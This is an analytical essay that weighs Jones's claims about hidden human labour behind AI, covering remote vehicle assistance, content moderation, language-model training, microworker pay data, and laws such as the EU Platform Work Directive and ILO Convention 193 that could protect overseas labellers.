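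Even a brief answer from a remote assistant can matter a great deal. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that relied on wrong information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants step in, and all seven refused to say. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell how much the cars depend on people in difficult situations. Jones could fairly call this hidden labour, but it is closer to verification than to impersonation, and the software still does nearly all the driving.

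### Content moderation

Jones writes that algorithms do not decide what counts as pornography or hate speech on Facebook and Twitter. He is right if he means that people write the rules and label the examples from which the software learns, but wrong if he means that a person judges each post. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how they use automated moderation, its likely error rate and how many human moderators they have for each EU language. The biggest platforms have reported millions of removals by software alone, as well as thousands of moderators.

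Those totals don't show how well software handles hate speech. Spam and copies of banned videos are easy to recognise, but a slur is harder to judge because it may be an attack, a quotation or a joke between friends. New material also tends to need human review first. One worker Tubaro and colleagues interviewed spent 30 hours a week for several weeks checking terrorist videos after the attacks of 2015 and 2016, because clients "were panicking". The researchers concluded that only a small part of moderation could be automated, which now looks too cautious. Jones told Jacobin that Google and Facebook were open about wanting to automate the work.

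### Language models

The programs behind chatbots also depend on human labour. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. People then write examples of good answers and rank several of the model's own answers to the same question. A second program learns to predict these rankings. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second program, which can score far more answers than people could.

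A small amount of this labour can have a large effect. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors to help train a model. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model with more than 100 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Jones could cite this as proof of how much the workers contribute, but they did their work before the model went into use, and nobody ranks its answers before they reach the customer.

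By 2026 developers had found ways to use less of this routine rating. They hire more specialists, such as lawyers and scientists, to train models in their fields, and they have other models judge answers against written principles. In mathematics and programming, they often need no human or model judge, because a program can check whether a solution is correct or the code passes its tests. The model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. In 2020 Tubaro and colleagues thought this method, reinforcement learning, was suited only to specific domains such as games, which was one reason they expected the demand for human labels to last. People still have to write many of the problems, principles and tests, but one test can grade any number of attempts.

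The results are very hard to explain by people working unseen while the AI is in use. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (Kagan-Kans 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). This is half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. A hidden worker could not have looked up the proof, because nobody had one. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). That is close to Jones's complaint about hidden labour, except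 that the neglected workers are mathematicians and physicists.

People can do freelance work, so it needs a different argument. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. That score would have been far higher if freelancers had secretly been doing the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

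### Do microworkers automate their own jobs?

Jones's dismissal of the automated future is hard to reconcile with his other prediction, that microworkers are training the systems that will replace them. He tried to hold both views in the Guardian, where he wrote that work increasingly serves "to show robots how to do our jobs", even if this often remains "a far-flung fantasy". The views are consistent if the training was real but had not yet succeeded, which was a reasonable description of much of AI in 2021. As the training succeeds, though, his prediction comes true and the automated future becomes harder to dismiss.

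This has already begun to happen with routine labelling. Tubaro and colleagues noticed early on that computers had become good at telling a dog from another animal, so requesters wanted people for finer details instead. In 2025 Rest of World reported that AI was replacing Venezuelan migrants who had lived on clickwork. Business Insider reported that in September of that year Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 of the generalists who labelled data for its chatbot, and announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

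Total spending on human-made data seems to have grown. Tubaro and colleagues cite a forecast that the market for producing and labelling AI data would grow from over $500 million in 2018 to $1.2 billion by 2023. The later estimate of $3.77 billion for 2024 suggests that it grew at least that fast, though the two figures may not count the same things. This supports their view that AI keeps creating new work for people as it takes over the old. But the new work often goes to different people. A Venezuelan who has spent years drawing boxes round pedestrians can't easily move on to marking answers in law or physics, so microworkers can lose their livelihoods to the systems they trained even while the industry spends more on human labour.

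## Who answers for the workers in the AI supply chain

Jones's case for protecting microworkers starts with their pay. He writes that people on Mechanical Turk earn less than $2 an hour and get nothing for many tasks.

### What microworkers earn

The $2 figure goes back to *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017), which used a browser extension to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. Counting all the time between accepting and submitting each task gave a median wage of $1.77 an hour, but this counts the same minute twice when a worker has two tasks open. Correcting for the overlap raised the median to $2.11, and adding the short gaps between tasks lowered it to $1.99. Jones's figure is therefore about right for the typical worker in those years. About 4 per cent of workers earned more than the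 American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

The average requester paid much more than this, at $11.58 an hour. But the requesters who paid badly posted far more tasks, and one of them posted over 400,000. Pay also varied with the kind of task. Transcribing images typically paid $1.13 an hour, while evaluating videos paid about $10.

These records were several years old when Jones used them. A British survey from January 2022 suggests slightly higher pay. The median Mechanical Turk worker in that survey earned £2 an hour, or about $2.70 at the time, which is still far below any rich country's minimum wage.

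Jones also cites the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, for the claim that 15 per cent of tasks go unpaid. Amazon puts the rejection rate on Mechanical Turk at under 1 per cent. Both figures can be right, because workers also go unpaid for reasons other than rejection. Among the tasks whose outcome Hara and colleagues knew, requesters had rejected 0.6 per cent. But workers gave up on 12.8 per cent of all tasks before submitting them, and were not paid for those either. Together that makes about 13 per cent, close to the ILO's figure, though the ILO surveyed workers on several platforms and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

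The records don't show why workers abandoned tasks. Some may have disliked the task, while others will have run into a broken page or confusing instructions. Workers also have a reason to abandon a task that is going badly, because a rejection lowers their approval rate and many requesters accept only workers with a high one. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that requesters treat workers fairly.

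Searching for tasks also takes time. A worker who earns £6 for an hour of paid tasks but spends another 30 minutes finding them makes only £4 an hour (£6 ÷ 1.5). Almost 30 per cent of the workers in the British survey lost at least that much time. The American records put search time much lower, at under 5 per cent of working time, but they include only gaps of up to a minute, so they miss any longer search.

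Conditions had not improved much by 2025, when Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, rated 16 online work platforms. HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds* reports that only four could show that their workers consistently earned the local minimum wage after costs. Fairwork asks platforms for proof, so some of the other 12 may also have met that standard. But 31 per cent of the more than 750 workers it surveyed had at some point gone unpaid for their work. The ratings also cover freelance sites such as Upwork, so they are only a rough guide to microwork.

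### Badly paid and fairly satisfied

In *Rise and Grind*, a report for Autonomy, Jones and Muldoon (2022) surveyed 1,189 microworkers in the UK and interviewed 17 of them at length. The workers came from Clickworker, Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a British site that mostly hosts academic and consumer surveys. Microwork paid 95 per cent of them less than the minimum wage and almost two in three less than £4 an hour. More than half received no pension from any of their jobs, and 36 per cent had started microwork during the pandemic.

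The political scientist James Muldoon then used the same survey for an academic article with a different emphasis. *‘Neither work nor leisure’* (Muldoon and Apostolidis, 2023) reports that 59 per cent of the workers were satisfied or very satisfied. Three-quarters got less than a tenth of their income from microwork, and only 13 per cent relied on it as their main source. Many interviewees did not consider microwork real work. One compared it to going on Facebook, and another logged on when there was nothing to watch on Netflix.

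The University of Exeter's *Coronavirus pandemic has led to more “microworking”* reports that half of the workers also had a full-time job, and only one in ten spent more than ten hours a week on the platforms. These findings are hard to reconcile with Jones's picture of people who have no other choice. Jones could reply that one in five had no other paid work, and that satisfaction was lower among people who depended on the money. The interviews also left out Mechanical Turk, where workers were the least satisfied, because its rules stopped them from giving the researchers an email address. Muldoon himself contrasts British workers with those elsewhere, who work long hours on the platforms to pay for essentials.

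The survey shows that accepting low pay is weak evidence of desperation. Some people accepted £4 an hour because they needed the money, others because they were bored, curious or winding down after work. The two groups compete for the same tasks, so someone who labels images while watching football can help to keep pay low for someone who needs it for rent. Some workers' satisfaction is therefore no argument against a minimum rate for those who need the money.

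### The defence of microwork as income

The World Bank and firms such as Sama defend this work by pointing to people who lack alternatives. In refugee camps and slums, they argue, digital tasks provide income that the local economy can't, and require little more than a computer and an internet connection. Jones answers that microwork gives these people neither rights nor security, and pays just enough to keep them alive without offering a way out of their situation.

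The defenders are right that people who choose a bad job because the alternatives are worse will usually be worse off if they lose it, a point Jones tends to pass over. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Few of those workers will have welcomed the news. But the cuts also support Jones's argument about job security, since one foreign client's decision was enough to end more than a thousand jobs.

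The disagreement is over the terms of the work. A job that is better than nothing is worth keeping, but that does not justify paying $2 an hour if the requester would still have bought the work at $4. How far pay can rise depends on what the requester would do instead. Software can now do much of the routine labelling, so people could easily lose that work if rates rose. The risk is smaller for content moderation and specialist work, where requesters still find people hard to replace.

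### What Jones would change

Jones proposes remedies at three levels. The most practical are rules for the platforms, which Jones and Muldoon set out for Britain. Requesters would pay workers a "finder's fee" for time spent searching, and would pay for the tests workers take before a task. In the worked example, paying for the search at the same rate would bring the worker back to £6 an hour. But a platform can't easily tell someone who is looking for work from someone who has left the page open. It might respond by admitting fewer people, which would help those who got in but shut out the rest.

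The report also recommends that workers be able to rate requesters. Mechanical Turk workers have had a version of this for years in Turkopticon, an independent site that Lilly Irani helped create. Ratings can help an individual worker, because more than a quarter of the requesters in the American records paid above the minimum wage. But the good tasks soon run out if everyone goes after them. Ratings will raise pay generally only if bad requesters struggle to find workers, and Jones's own theory of a surplus population predicts that they won't.

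Jones and Muldoon want the law to require a messaging system on every platform and to give microworkers the right to bargain collectively. Messaging would need limits on tasks where the platform checks accuracy by comparing independent answers. Bargaining faces a legal obstacle in many countries, where competition law can treat self-employed people who agree on a price as a cartel. Formal recognition of the right to organise is also not enough to ensure bargaining, as six of the platforms that Fairwork rated accept this right, but none could show that it bargained with workers.

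Worker action is the second level. Jones looks to strikes and alliances between microworkers and other people at the edges of the labour market. Strikes on open platforms are very difficult because requesters can replace strikers within minutes and may never notice they have gone. Moderators have more power because they need training and often work in the same building. Many British microworkers would also be hard to recruit to a union. Few of those interviewed belonged to any online group for microworkers, and people seldom join a union for something they regard as a hobby.

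Finally, Jones wants a society in which people depend less on wages, through a basic income and more free time. This is his only remedy that addresses the cause he identifies, because people with a guaranteed income could refuse bad work. A basic income would make low pay less harmful, but the British survey suggests it would not raise pay much. Most of the workers surveyed already had another income and still accepted less than £4 an hour, and several used microwork to fill what one called "dead time". A basic income would also have to exist in Kenya or Venezuela to help the workers Jones worries about most, and those governments have far less money to pay for it.

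### Does the law reach a labeller abroad?

A self-employed woman in Nairobi might label street scenes for a European car maker through a subcontractor. Any law that protects her has to cover the self-employed, apply outside the car maker's own country and extend to subcontracted work.

| Law | Covers the self-employed? | Covers her in Kenya? | Covers subcontracted work? | Position in December 2026 |
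|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Partly | No | Yes | Most member states have missed the deadline |
| ILO Convention 193 | Yes, but without a minimum wage | Only if Kenya ratifies it | Yes | Not yet in force |
| EU due diligence directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Applies to companies from July 2029 |
| Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama | Untested | Yes | In dispute | Meta's responsibility unsettled |

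*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is the most detailed of these. If a platform directs and controls people's work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Even self-employed workers can demand written reasons when an automated system leads to a refusal to pay them. Workers hired through an intermediary must have the same protection as those the platform hires directly. Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) explains that the directive also requires platforms to give workers a private channel for communicating and organising. Jones and Muldoon had asked for something very close to this in Britain.

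But the directive covers only work done in the EU. It could benefit a labeller in Lisbon who uses an American platform, but not the woman in Nairobi, even if she worked for a German one. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all the others missed it. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

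The ILO adopted the first international treaty on platform work in June 2026, by 406 votes to 8. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193, covers self-employed workers as well as online work, the informal economy and subcontracting chains. De Stefano (2026), a legal scholar who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that an online worker should therefore be able to stop viewing harmful content without a penalty.

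The convention is much weaker on pay. Countries must ensure that employees on platforms receive the minimum wage, but for the self-employed they need only "give consideration" to it. The labeller in Nairobi would gain a right to be paid whatever the platform had agreed, on time and in full, even if that was $2 an hour. The convention also places its duties on platforms and intermediaries, so the car maker that ordered the labels would have no duties under it.

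The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, which must then apply it to platforms operating and people working in their territory. Kenya could find it hard to enforce a ruling against a platform with no office or assets there. The convention takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't be in force before June 2027. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

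The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to passing the test because it starts from the company at the top of the chain. It requires large companies to look for human-rights abuses among their suppliers, including indirect ones abroad, and take reasonable steps to end them. The rights it lists include an adequate living income for self-employed workers. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to narrow it to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are big enough, but many AI start-ups are not. Lawmakers also dropped the common European rules on suing companies for damages, so the woman in Nairobi would have to rely on a regulator to act or find a national law that lets her sue.

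Workers in Kenya have instead gone to court under existing laws. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over his working conditions. Another 43 moderators followed in March 2023. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) summarises their argument that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the country's courts could hear claims against Meta. The ruling matters well beyond Kenya because companies that hire through contractors abroad usually hope to avoid being sued there.

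The moderators can sue Meta, but whether the company answers for workers it never formally employed was still in dispute in November 2026, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*. Thirty former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million), Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. A victory would help a freelance labeller less than it might seem, because the moderators were Sama's employees, worked set jobs and could point to Meta's control over them, whereas she may have done a hundred tiny tasks for requesters whose names she never learned.

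Governments also have reasons not to press too hard. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took the matter to Kenya's president when the moderators' claims threatened its business. A country that wants outsourcing jobs has to worry about losing the next contract to a neighbour with weaker rules. Duties on the company that buys the work would reduce this problem, because they would apply wherever that company found its labellers.

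### Requiring companies to disclose the labour

None of these laws is much use to a worker who can't identify the company their work is for. This is the best argument for making companies disclose the human labour in their AI products. The law could require a car maker to report its labelling suppliers and their subcontractors, the countries where people do the work, and the lowest hourly rate they earn once unpaid time is counted. Inspectors would then know where to look and workers would know whom to sue. Telling workers the purpose of a project before they accept it would also let them refuse military work, which the labellers on Project Maven had no chance to do.

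Customers would benefit from knowing different facts, such as how often a person steps in while the product is running. Prosecutors already pursue companies that lie to investors about automation, but those cases protect the investors. A company that says nothing may not have broken any law.

Companies will object that such lists reveal their plans to competitors. That is a fair objection to publishing a project's details before launch, but a much weaker one to publishing suppliers' names and pay rates a year later, or giving them to a regulator in confidence. Convention 193 directs governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, so companies would probably cite it to argue for narrow rules.

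Disclosure alone doesn't raise workers' pay. Amazon advertises its on-demand workforce to cloud customers, who can treat cheap labour as an attraction. The EU makes the largest online platforms publish how many moderators they have, but these figures don't show what a moderator earns. Clothing companies can lose customers over a sweatshop because shoppers see the label and can buy another shirt. Few people choose a chatbot or a bus route based on who labelled its data, so publicity will put less pressure on AI companies unless a regulator, a court or a union can act on what they disclose.
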